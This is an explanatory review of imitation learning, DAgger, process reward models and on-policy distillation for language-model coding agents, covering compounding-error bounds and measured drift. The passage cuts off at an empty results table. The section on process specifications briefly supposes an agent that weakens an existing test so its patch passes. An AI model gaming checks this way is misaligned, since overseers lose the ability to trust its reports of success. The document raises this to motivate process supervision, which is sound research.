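# Process reward models and behaviour cloning in agent training under distribution shift

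## How agents are trained by imitation and by reward

Behaviour cloning trains an AI agent to imitate the actions a more capable teacher took in recorded demonstrations. For language-model agents, this is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its best-known weakness is distribution shift. The demonstrations cover situations a competent teacher gets into, but the trained agent makes its own mistakes and ends up in situations they don't cover. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the agent practise, but the usual feedback is a single pass or fail at the end of a long attempt. Process reward models give more detailed feedback by scoring each step. Combining them with SFT might provide some of the benefits of practice with fewer resources.

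### A coding agent at work

An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools and reading what the environment returns. An agent that repairs software, for example, receives a bug report and a copy of the code. It searches the files for the function in the report, opens one, edits a few lines, runs the tests, reads the error message, edits again and submits a patch. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on 2,338 real software issues and allowed each attempt at most 100 exchanges with the environment.

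A step is one full action of the agent, meaning the reasoning it writes together with the tool call or message that follows. Many papers call this a turn. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps and observations in one attempt, from the bug report to the patch. The state is everything the agent has in view when it chooses a step. If x is the task, a_1 the first step and o_1 what the environment returned after it, then the state at step t is

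```
s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, ..., a_(t-1), o_(t-1))
```

A state in this sense is a history, so it includes the agent's earlier mistakes. If the agent edits the wrong file at step 4, that edit is part of the state at step 5 and every later step.

The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each step a in each state s. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and training changes the model's parameters, θ. A step consists of many tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one after another), and the log-probability of the step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes this as two nested decision problems, with the choice of tokens inside the choice of steps. Standard software for training on human feedback typically handles only the choice of tokens, because it treats a single reply as the whole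 episode.

### Copying a teacher

Call the model in training the student, and the stronger model or person who supplies the demonstrations the teacher. Behaviour cloning minimises this loss:

```
L(θ) = − E[ log π(a|s) ],   with s from d_T and a from π_T
```

E stands for an average over states s and steps a. The states come from d_T, the distribution of states that arise when the teacher does the task, and each a is the step that the teacher's policy π_T took in that state. The student gives that step a probability of π(a|s). The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01, and training lowers the average loss.

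In practice, developers filter the demonstrations first. For their supervised baseline, Li and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter teacher attempt every training task, ran the tests on its patches and kept only the 684 trajectories that passed. The student then had a dense training signal, with a target for every token of every step it copied, but the quality filter was coarse because the tests accepted or rejected each trajectory whole. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which introduces human judgements of individual steps by tool-using agents, makes the same criticism of fine-tuning on successes and reinforcement learning on outcomes, since both typically supervise at the level of the trajectory. A successful repair may include a pointless search or a bad edit that the teacher later undid, and the loss treats those steps the same as the rest.

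The other limitation lies in d_T. Supervised imitation minimises the average loss over the teacher's states, but the loss that matters in use is the average over the states the student itself reaches (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). State drift, which the literature calls covariate shift or exposure bias, occurs when the student's states depart from its training data. Its effects can grow with the length of the task.

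### Learning from results

In online reinforcement learning the current student acts, receives a reward and learns from those fresh attempts. The objective is

```
J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ],   with trajectories τ from the student's own policy π
```

where R(τ) is the outcome reward, a single score for the finished attempt. For the coding agent it is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. To increase J, training follows its gradient, the direction of change in θ that raises it fastest. Up to a constant factor this is

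```
∇J(θ) = E[ A(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) ],   with s from d_π and a from π
```

Here d_π is the distribution of states that the student's policy produces. The advantage A(s,a) is how much better the expected final result is when the policy takes step a in state s than when it takes its average step in that state. Training makes a step more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

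The true advantages are unknown, so each method estimates them. GRPO, a common method, has the student attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Li and colleagues used eight attempts per task in their GRPO baseline. If two of the eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so every step of the two successes gets an advantage of +0.75 and every step of the six failures gets −0.25, before rescaling. Training therefore makes a careless edit more likely if the attempt happened to pass, and a correct diagnosis less likely if the attempt failed. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the task.

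Researchers call a reward sparse when it scores an agent's final result without identifying which step went wrong. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a student model that answers 21 to an arithmetic problem and learns that this is wrong, but not whether it mistook the order of operations or made an arithmetic error.

### Scoring the steps

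A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a trajectory. Much of the early evidence comes from mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison between supervising the reasoning and supervising only the final answers, using grade-school problems. The two methods led to nearly the same share of wrong answers. But one model trained on final answers alone had a faulty step in 12.4% of its solutions with correct answers, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with a PRM built on human step labels. Raters disagreed a good deal, so both figures are rough.

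Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder competition-style problems and collected about 800,000 human step labels. Their PRM chose the best of many candidate solutions to each problem and solved 78.2% of a test set this way, more than a scorer trained on outcomes. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, so the result concerns selecting good solutions and leaves open what happens when a model is trained against the scores. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, treat ranking candidates at the time of use and supplying rewards for reinforcement learning as the two main uses of a PRM.

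Agents differ from mathematical solutions in ways that affect what a step score can mean. In a written proof, the next state is the old text plus a new line. An agent's environment can respond unpredictably, as Choudhury points out, so no search can list the future states in advance. It is also harder to judge whether an agent's step is right or wrong. Opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant may be a mistake or a sensible way to rule something out. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also argues that, unlike in mathematics, the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes.

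Choudhury accordingly defines the PRM as an estimate of later success:

```
Q(s,a) = expected final result after taking step a in state s
         and then continuing with policy π
```

An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the policy's average value in the same state. Both scores depend on the policy. A risky edit has a higher Q-value for an agent that can read a stack trace and recover than for one that cannot. The human labels in the mathematical studies instead recorded whether the reasoning was sound up to that point, regardless of who would continue it.

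### Standards for good procedure

Trainers can score an agent on whether it eventually succeeds, and also on whether it goes about the task properly. A process specification is a standard for how a task should be done. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification exactly, as the subset of all possible trajectories that are acceptable. Written as a function φ, it equals 1 for trajectories in the subset and 0 for all others. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid must reach a charging tile without touching lava and, if it has stepped in water, must dry off before it charges. The agent's final position alone doesn't show whether it followed the last rule, because that depends on the route.

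A specification for the coding agent might require it to reproduce the bug before editing, leave the existing tests unchanged, and run them after the last change. An agent that weakens a test so that its patch passes would earn the full outcome reward but violate the specification. The definition applies only to complete trajectories, so scoring individual steps requires further decisions, such as how much credit a step earns for bringing the attempt closer to compliance.

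Some specifications exist in writing. Ought, which developed the research assistant Elicit, argued in 2022 for supervising the process of AI systems instead of their results, and sketched a specification for literature reviews. Its steps are to clarify the question, search for candidate papers, check each for relevance, study design and risk of bias, discard those that fail, and combine what remains. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025), a model adapts general principles such as correctness, relevance and consistency into a scoring guide for each trajectory.

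A specification is latent when nobody has written it down and a learner must infer it. In the model used by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a teacher tries to satisfy an unknown specification φ, and the learner sees the resulting trajectories and searches a set of candidate specifications for the most probable one. A candidate gains support when the teacher satisfies it much more often than random behaviour would. For example, if the teacher runs the failing test before the first edit in every demonstration of bug repair, which random commands would almost never produce, that is strong evidence for a rule requiring it. An incidental habit, such as always listing the directory first, could gain support in the same way. The search also cannot find a rule outside the candidate set.

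A specification can help an agent that drifts because it may still apply in situations the demonstrations don't cover. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) notes that if the workspace changes, the same abstract description yields a different set of acceptable trajectories. For example, "dry off before charging" still makes sense on a grid where no one has given a demonstration. A learned numerical reward can fail when the workspace changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show a reward, fitted to demonstrations on a single grid, that led the agent safely around the lava. When they removed one charging tile, the highest-scoring route ran through the lava.

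### Two choices in every method

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) separates where the training states come from and what signal the student gets in them, two decisions that the name of a training method tends to combine. The same teacher giving the same kind of correction can set the student a different problem depending on whose states it corrects. The teacher's next step shows how to continue good work if it follows the teacher's own orderly search of the code, but shows how to recover if it follows the student breaking an import.

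Thinking Machines compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Copying a teacher is like watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. The third method is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves. Training is called on-policy when it uses what the current student produces and off-policy when it uses what someone else produced.

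Li and colleagues put these methods into one formula. Each round of training adjusts θ to maximise

```
E[ w(s,a) log π(a|s) ],   with s from a chosen state source
                          and a from a chosen action source
```

sometimes with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier policy. The weight w(s,a) sets how strongly training pushes the probability of step a up or, if the weight is negative, down. During an update the states, actions and weights count as fixed data, and only log π(a|s) changes. The action source supplies the step that training makes more or less likely, which need not be the step that anyone carried out.

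| Method | States from | Actions from | Weight w(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| Policy gradient | Student | Student | Advantage A(s,a) |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | log(teacher's probability of a ÷ student's probability of a) |
| DAgger | Mixture of teacher and student, shifting towards the student | Teacher | 1 |

On-policy distillation still trains the student on its own attempts, but replaces the outcome reward with a comparison against the teacher. A step's weight is positive if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and zero if the probabilities are equal. The average weight over the student's steps is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, which measures how far the student's probability distribution is from the teacher's. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal,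 Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly different form, which compares the full next-token distributions on text the student generated and allows several measures of divergence. Both forms need the teacher's probabilities, which developers of closed models generally withhold.

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In each round, the student attempts the task, the teacher labels each state the student reached with the action it would have taken, and the student retrains on all the state-action pairs collected so far. The teacher can also take some of the steps itself, more of them in early rounds, so that a weak student does not fill the dataset with hopeless situations. DAgger needs only the teacher's actions, so the teacher can be a closed model. It uses the same loss as behaviour cloning and differs only in the states it trains on.

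Some recent work instead stresses how close supervised fine-tuning already is to reinforcement learning. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a policy gradient that gives every demonstration the same, maximal advantage. *GFT* (2026) shows that the ordinary fine-tuning gradient exactly equals the expected policy gradient when outputs are sampled from the student and the reward is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and 0 otherwise, divided by the student's probability of producing that output. The derivation is correct and suggests better ways to weight the gradient. But when an agent learns by copying recorded steps, the history before each step still comes from the teacher, so rewriting the gradient does not expose the student to new states.

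A process reward model enters the common formula through the weight w. It can weight the steps of recorded demonstrations, so that the teacher's pointless searches count for less and its decisive edits for more, or it can weight the steps the student takes itself. Changing the weight does not change whether the training states come from the teacher or the student. Even so, a scorer that reliably rewards good procedure might teach habits that keep the student out of trouble, or that still work once it has drifted from the demonstrations. This leaves the question of whether step scores also correct the mismatch between the states the student trains on and those it meets in use.

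## Why small imitation errors can grow with the length of a task

How much a mismatch between training states and working states hurts performance depends on the length of the task and on what happens after a mistake. A theoretical result from 2010 shows that the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, while one from 2024 shows that it need not grow with the number of steps at all. Both are correct, but they hold different things fixed, and the conditions behind the 2024 result are hard to meet when a small model copies a large one.

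### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the pessimistic result. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. (On its own, T is the number of steps. As a subscript it still marks the teacher.) Suppose that in states from the teacher's own runs, the student picks a different step from the teacher with average probability ε. This is roughly the error rate a developer would measure on held-out demonstrations. Then

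```
student's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + T²ε
```

The argument is simplest when the teacher always makes the same choice in the same state. Until its first mistake, the student has made the same choices as the teacher, so it is in a state the teacher could have reached, and the measured error rate applies. The probability that the student makes any mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, the student may be in a state no demonstration covers, and in the worst case its cost is 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound.

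If a student has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 50-step task, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If the student never recovers, it is off course at step t unless its first t choices were all right. The expected number of steps off course is then the sum of 1 − 0.99^t over the 50 steps, or about 11. If it recovers at once, only the mistaken steps count, and the expected number is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

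| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one error | Expected steps off course, no recovery | Expected steps off course, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 39% | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 37.2 | 1 |
| 200 | 87% | 114.3 | 2 |

Going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the expected loss by about 20 if the agent doesn't recover from mistakes, and by 5 if it does. Without recovery, growth slows on the longest tasks because the agent can't be off course for more steps than the task has. The bound for the 50-step task is 25, more than twice the exact figure, mostly because it is calculated as if every mistake happened at the start.

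In some problems, expected mistakes grow quadratically with task length. Ross and colleagues cite one in which the student predicts a sequence, using each output as the input to the next prediction. With a 1% error rate on correct inputs, the formula for that problem gives 9.4 expected mistakes over 50 steps.

### How DAgger makes the growth linear

The bound is quadratic because ε describes the student only in the teacher's states. DAgger instead measures and reduces errors in the states the student reaches, because the teacher labels those states in every round. Any share of the steps that the teacher takes itself has to shrink towards zero on average. The procedure ends by keeping the student that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that after N rounds, with N roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the students satisfies

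```
student's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + u·T·ε_N + a constant
```

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. The quantity u measures recoverability. It is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

To see where the linear growth comes from, suppose the student controls the first part of an attempt and the teacher finishes it. Moving the handover one step later gives the student one more decision. The student disagrees with the teacher on that decision with some probability, and a disagreement adds at most u. After T such moves, the student controls the whole attempt, and the total added is at most u times T times the student's average error rate in the states it reaches itself.

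For a coding agent, opening an irrelevant file might have a u of about 1, because a competent teacher would close it and carry on. Deleting the only copy of an hour's work could ruin most of the attempt, even if the teacher took over. If u is as large as T, the DAgger bound also grows quadratically with T. In the 50-step example, with u = 5 and the error rate still at 1%, the bound adds about 2.5 steps, compared with 11 with no recovery.

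We can't assume the 1% carries over, though, because the student now has to imitate the teacher across more varied states, including messy ones, so ε_N may be larger than ε. If no policy available to the student fits all those states well, DAgger stops the errors from compounding, but the error rate stays high. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and neural networks' training losses don't have that shape.

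The practical requirement is a teacher who can answer questions about any state, which a file of old demonstrations can't do. A human teacher has to judge situations out of context, often many of them, while a language-model teacher only has to read the history and propose a step. However, its proposal may be poor in a state it would never have entered itself.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart-racing game, a human demonstrated the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and never showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because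 it had no examples of what to do there, and more demonstrations from the planner did not help. The DAgger player learned to get free because it got stuck during training and the planner labelled those states.

### Log loss and whole trajectories

The quadratic bound is stated for a fixed error rate per step, but a developer fixes the number of demonstrations, and training determines the error rate. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how many demonstrations behaviour cloning needs to reach a given level of performance (its sample complexity) when trained with the usual log loss, −log π(a|s) for each demonstrated step.

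Adding up this loss over one demonstration gives the negative log-probability that the student would make that whole series of choices. Minimising it is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of complete trajectories. For a deterministic teacher the result is

```
teacher's expected payoff − student's expected payoff ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n
```

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total payoff, |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The number of steps does not appear. With a pass-or-fail payoff (R = 1), a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether the task takes 50 steps or 500. A neural network has far more than a million candidate settings, so this figure only illustrates the formula, but the proof extends to infinite classes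 with a suitable measure of their complexity.

The proof avoids the extra factors of T by counting mistakes per attempt. If the student and the teacher start from the same point and face the same random outcomes from the environment, they follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance of any disagreement is therefore the same whether it is measured along the teacher's path or the student's. The shortfall is at most R times this chance, however badly the student behaves after the first disagreement.

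The earlier example shows how the two results are consistent. An error rate of 1% per step over 50 steps means that 39% of attempts contain an error. Holding the rate at 1% as the task gets longer therefore assumes a student that completes fewer and fewer attempts without an error. In the 2024 analysis, a given number of demonstrations limits the chance of an error anywhere in the attempt. If that chance is 5%, the rate per step must be about 0.1% at 50 steps and 0.01% at 500. Putting ε = 0.05/T into the old bound gives 0.05T, which is linear in T. If the payoff is a single pass or fail, the loss is at most 0.05 at any length.

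Three conditions support this conclusion:

- **The total payoff stays fixed as the task gets longer.** One pass-or-fail result satisfies this. If every step can earn or lose a point, R equals T and the loss grows linearly.
- **The complexity of the policy class, log |Π|, does not grow with the number of steps.** This is plausible when one set of parameters makes every decision. A separate policy for each step would bring back a factor of T.
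- **The class contains the teacher's policy.** The technical name is realizability. It means that some setting of the student's parameters would reproduce the teacher exactly.

Learning is slower when the teacher makes random choices, as language models usually do. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. For a pass-or-fail payoff, the shortfall still does not depend on the task length T.

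Foster and colleagues also show that online imitation can't do better than cloning in general. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which the learner can recover from one wrong step with almost no loss. Even if an algorithm can query the teacher, it can't beat cloning's rate on this problem by more than a constant factor.

In their experiments, lengthening a simulated walking task and an Atari game from 50 to 500 steps did not widen the gap between student and teacher, but the gap did grow when a small transformer had to close longer strings of brackets. Their measure of network complexity also rose with string length, which suggests that longer strings needed a more complex policy and so violated the second condition. In every experiment, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, with fresh random weights. This guaranteed realizability,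 but it also means the experiments provide little evidence about students smaller than their teachers.

Querying the teacher can still help with particular problems. If each step has its own policy, DAgger's bound replaces R with the recoverability u. In another constructed problem, the teacher's first move follows a very complicated random pattern and its second move is simple. A cloner must learn the pattern, or it will reach second states for which it has no examples. A student that can query the teacher may ignore the pattern and learn only how to recover at the second move. Deliberate exploration can also help by visiting states that reveal which policy the teacher follows.

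In another example, which bears directly on step scores, the teacher reports how good each available action is. A student that receives these reports in its own states learns from a handful of attempts. Attaching the same reports to the teacher's recorded states doesn't speed up learning in this way, because they still don't cover the states the student will reach. Foster and colleagues call their examples somewhat contrived, so the examples prove that such a gap can exist but don't show how common it is.

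### Three regimes of difficulty

Realizability also explains why behaviour cloning does well on some problems and badly on others. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) had already sorted imitation problems into three regimes on a similar basis.

In the easy regime, the student can represent the teacher's policy. With enough data, its error rate gets so close to zero that it stays small even when multiplied by T². The recommendation for this case is to collect more data and use a flexible model.

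In the hard regime, the student can't represent the teacher's policy, so some error always remains, and some of those errors lead to states the teacher never visits. Quadratic growth in error with task length is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the student can query the teacher.

Between these lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. Some error remains, but the teacher occasionally visits every state the student will reach. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the student and the teacher visit any one state. Behaviour cloning then adds at most

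```
the smaller of  T·C·u·ε  and  T²ε
```

In the 50-step example, C = 5 and u = 1 give 2.5 instead of 25. If a human driver sometimes drifts towards the kerb and steers back, a cloned driver can learn that recovery from the demonstration.

For this middle regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that use existing demonstrations and a simulator without querying the teacher again. One version weights each demonstrated step by the estimated ratio of how often the student visits that state to how often the teacher does. This changes only w in the common formula for training methods. The method needs a simulator because the weights depend on where the student goes. If the estimated ratios are accurate, the factor C disappears from the bound. Weighting can't help with states the teacher never visited, because the demonstrations contain no steps from those states.

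The paper also tests cloning on seven standard control benchmarks, using 25 demonstrations each, and finds that almost all are in the easy regime. On CartPole, both the teacher and the clone scored the maximum of 500. On Hopper, the clone scored 3,258 against the teacher's 3,554, and on HalfCheetah it scored slightly higher than the teacher. Only Ant showed a large gap, and its scores varied so much between runs that the difference is hard to interpret. Good results on such benchmarks therefore don't show that cloning withstands drift, because little drift occurred. The paper's main example of the harder problem is a self-driving car that learns to predict its next action from its last one. In the demonstrations, braking usually follows braking, so after one mistaken touch of the brake the car keeps braking.

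The kart and Mario experiments also look harder than these benchmarks. Both students were linear models that used image features, and the planner that taught the Mario student had access to the game's internal state, which the student did not. Both students were probably unable to represent their teachers' policies.

This scheme does not fit language-model agents well. Their state includes every word of the history so far, so a student's history almost never matches a recorded one exactly, and the ratio C can be enormous. In practice, a network gives similar outputs for similar histories, so the outcome depends on how well it generalises, which none of these bounds describes.

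### When a small student copies a larger teacher

Two of the three conditions under which cloning error does not grow with task length look reasonable for a language-model agent. The reward is often a single pass or fail, and the agent uses the same parameters for every decision, although longer tasks may require more complex behaviour. The third condition, realizability, requires that the student be able to represent the teacher's policy. This is doubtful in distillation, where a large teacher trains a small student, because the student has less capacity and more demonstrations don't increase it.

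*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses squared Hellinger distance to compare the distribution of whole outputs from the trained student with the teacher's. In some problems, the best available student is within 0.001 of the teacher, but training on next-token log loss produces one whose distance is, up to a constant factor, 0.001 times the length of the output. At 500 tokens, that distance is around 0.5, which is large. In other problems, log loss fails completely because the student assigns almost no probability to something the teacher does, which makes the loss extreme.

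Rohatgi and colleagues show that every method that adds up a loss over individual steps, including the usual online imitation methods, must in the worst case lose a factor proportional to the task's length, T. DAgger's guarantee, which is linear in T, is consistent with this. Some methods with other objectives avoid the factor, but they need impractical amounts of computation. The error also depends on how the student differs from the teacher. Foster and colleagues still get a bound without T if the best student is close to the teacher under a stricter measure, which heavily penalises neglecting anything the teacher might do.

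Querying the teacher may help a small student in another way. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) point out that a student can perform as well as its teacher without copying it. If two commands work equally well, a small network should not waste capacity learning which one the teacher tends to choose. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a student that can represent how much success follows from each action under the teacher's policy, but not the policy itself. In control tasks with a teacher network 64 units wide, OVI did better than cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, and its lead was largest when the student's network was much narrower than the teacher's.

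This advantage requires interaction with the environment. Viano and colleagues prove that with fixed demonstrations and the same weak assumption, the amount of data needed grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the teacher's policy. A student that matches the teacher's results by acting differently visits different states, and the recordings contain no information about those states. Judging actions may therefore be easier to learn than copying them, which is encouraging for process reward models, but in this analysis the benefit depends on training in the states the student itself visits.

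Limited capacity can't fully explain cloning's weaknesses, because on-policy distillation also beats supervised fine-tuning in cases where the student and teacher share an architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, attribute this to noise in the teacher. In their model, the teacher makes a good choice with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise samples its action from a noise distribution. The student learns only from this noisy teacher, but the goal is for it to perform as well as a clean one.

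The number of fixed demonstrations a student needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2), where η is the noise rate and T is the number of steps in the task. At 10% noise, this factor is about 240 for a 50-step task and about 46,000 for a 100-step task. It is this large because only 0.5% of 50-step demonstrations contain no noise, so the demonstrations rarely include the later states of a clean attempt. A student that acts for itself and queries the teacher at each step can reach those states and average out the teacher's errors. The number of attempts it needs grows only with T², so doubling the task length quadruples it.

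Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time, and on grade-school mathematics, with a teacher that sampled its words very randomly. Their on-policy method clearly beat cloning on both tasks, and roughly matched it when the teacher was without this noise. The theorem is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result, which guarantees that a clone can match the noisy teacher. The theorem also assumes that the student never learns which demonstrations succeeded, whereas developers often run tests and discard the failures.

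### Exposure bias in distillation

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define exposure bias as a difference between two averages:

```
exposure bias = divergence from the teacher on text the student wrote
              − divergence from the teacher on text the teacher wrote
```

The subtraction separates a student that copies poorly everywhere from one that copies well until it has to continue its own text. They then measure how much a single changed token matters by forcing a particular token at one point in the teacher's text, letting the teacher continue, and calculating how much the student's divergence rises. At points they call bridges, the next token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a derivation where a minus sign would ruin everything after it. At points they call gardens, many tokens would do, such as "great" in place of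 "excellent". The rise in divergence resembles recoverability in DAgger's bound, except that it varies from point to point and measures imitation instead of success at the task.

Their main experiment compared two training targets on the same teacher-written text. One was the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, and the other mixed those probabilities with the single token the teacher had chosen. The mixture made the student a worse copy of the teacher on the teacher's text, but it reduced exposure bias enough that the student performed better overall. In tests on seven main pairs of teacher and student, refined versions of the mixture also beat on-policy methods with about a tenth of the training compute. Changing the training target can therefore make drift less damaging even when the training states stay the same. The benchmarks were reasoning and coding tasks in which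 the model writes an answer without an environment that reacts to each step.

On-policy distillation trains the student on text it generates itself, which makes the quality of the teacher's advice the weak point. DAgger's guarantee uses the teacher's choice as the standard in every state. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes an effective learning horizon, the furthest position in the student's output at which the teacher's feedback is still useful. Beyond it, the student doesn't improve and its text keeps drifting away from anything the teacher would write. The horizon may also shorten as training continues. A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning gave a 1.7-billion-parameter student much worse guidance than a teacher of the student's own size trained in the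 same way. The quality of the guidance depended on whether the teacher gave higher probability to the student's correct attempts than to its incorrect ones.

The training objective also contributes to this fragility. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student that learns from several teachers, including the student's own starting version. Fine-tuning on the teachers' text leads towards the ordinary average of their probabilities, while the usual on-policy objective leads towards the geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1. If there are two possible answers, and an expert teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 while an uninformed teacher gives it 0.5, the ordinary average is about 0.75 and the geometric one about 0.91, so on-policy training preserves more of the expert's knowledge. But it can also nearly eliminate a correct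 answer when one teacher is confidently wrong. If the teachers give the correct answer 0.9 and 0.001, the ordinary average is about 0.45 and the geometric one about 0.09.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, studied long chains of reasoning with a 4-billion-parameter student and much larger teachers. As the text got longer, the student's predictions on its own text diverged further from its predictions on the teacher's text, and the teacher's predictions on the two texts also diverged further. The paper's method lets the student write until the teacher assigns a step too low a probability, with more tolerance where the teacher's own predictions are uncertain. The program then returns to the last sound step and has the teacher continue from there. The training example keeps the student's wrong turn and adds the teacher's correction after it, so the student trains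 on a recovery from its own mistake while the teacher works from a context it can handle. Fine-tuning on these examples improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

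## Measured drift in language-model agents and the effect of teacher corrections

The theory of compounding error allows for anything from a negligible loss to a quadratic one, so researchers have to measure how far language-model agents drift. Most of the evidence comes from software repair, where attempts run to dozens of steps and tests decide whether they succeeded. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems in training, and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it flawed. This section uses it only to compare training methods, because versions of a small model that share a starting point also share most of its contamination.

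### Two ways to measure drift

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the histories of two coding agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to those of their teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both agents had learned from the teacher's trajectories by behaviour cloning. The researchers picked ten issues at random and recorded 50 attempts by each model. At every step, an embedding model converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers.

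They then took groups of ten attempts, fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each group's numbers at a given step, and calculated the Fréchet distance between the student's groups and the teacher's. With a single number instead of 4,096, the square of this distance would be

```
(difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²
```

The distance between each cloned student and its teacher dipped until about step 10, rose sharply until about step 30 and then kept rising steadily. The distance between random groups of the teacher's own attempts stayed very low, so chance variation does not explain the rise.

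The distance measures how much the student's histories differ from the teacher's, not whether they are worse. It also grows when a student reads the right files in a different order. Each history contains all the earlier steps, so a difference at step 12 still contributes to the distance at step 40. With only ten issues and groups of ten attempts, the shape of the curve is more informative than its height.

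Li and colleagues measured how much a 4-billion-parameter student disagreed with its teacher. The student attempted 100 issues, and they compared the two models' probabilities at each point in the text it wrote. Under SFT, the KL divergence on the student's own states fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. At 0.10, the student typically gives the tokens it writes about a tenth more probability than the teacher would.

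State drift predicts this rebound, but overfitting could also produce it. If the student had memorised its few hundred demonstrations, it would also disagree with the teacher more on new teacher-written text, but Li and colleagues do not report the divergence on such text. The comparison with other methods is better evidence of drift, because the divergence stayed near 0.10 when the teacher also labelled states that the student had reached.

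### Letting the teacher take over

Lauffer and colleagues call their remedy on-policy expert corrections. The student starts each attempt, and the teacher replaces it at a random step between 0 and 30. A program rewrites the history in the teacher's format, without indicating that another model produced it, and the teacher continues until it submits a patch. The researchers keep the attempt if the patch passes the tests. They then train the student only on the teacher's steps, keeping the student's steps as context but leaving them out of the loss, which is known as masking.

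In one attempt, the student had to fix a YAML checker that ignored a user's list of files to skip. The student found the relevant code early, then spent most of its 29 steps rereading the same files in blocks of 50 lines, a loop that ordinary demonstrations rarely include. The teacher read to the end of the file, found two places where the code accepted only a single string, wrote a script to reproduce the fault and fixed it.

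The original DAgger does not show where the teacher's suggested step would have led. If the teacher instead takes over and finishes the task, the result is a patch that can be run against the tests. But only the teacher's first step then follows a history written entirely by the student, and the method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

For the main experiment, the 32-billion-parameter student had already learned from 2,000 of the teacher's trajectories. Lauffer and colleagues then trained it further on different mixtures:

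| Further training | Issues solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
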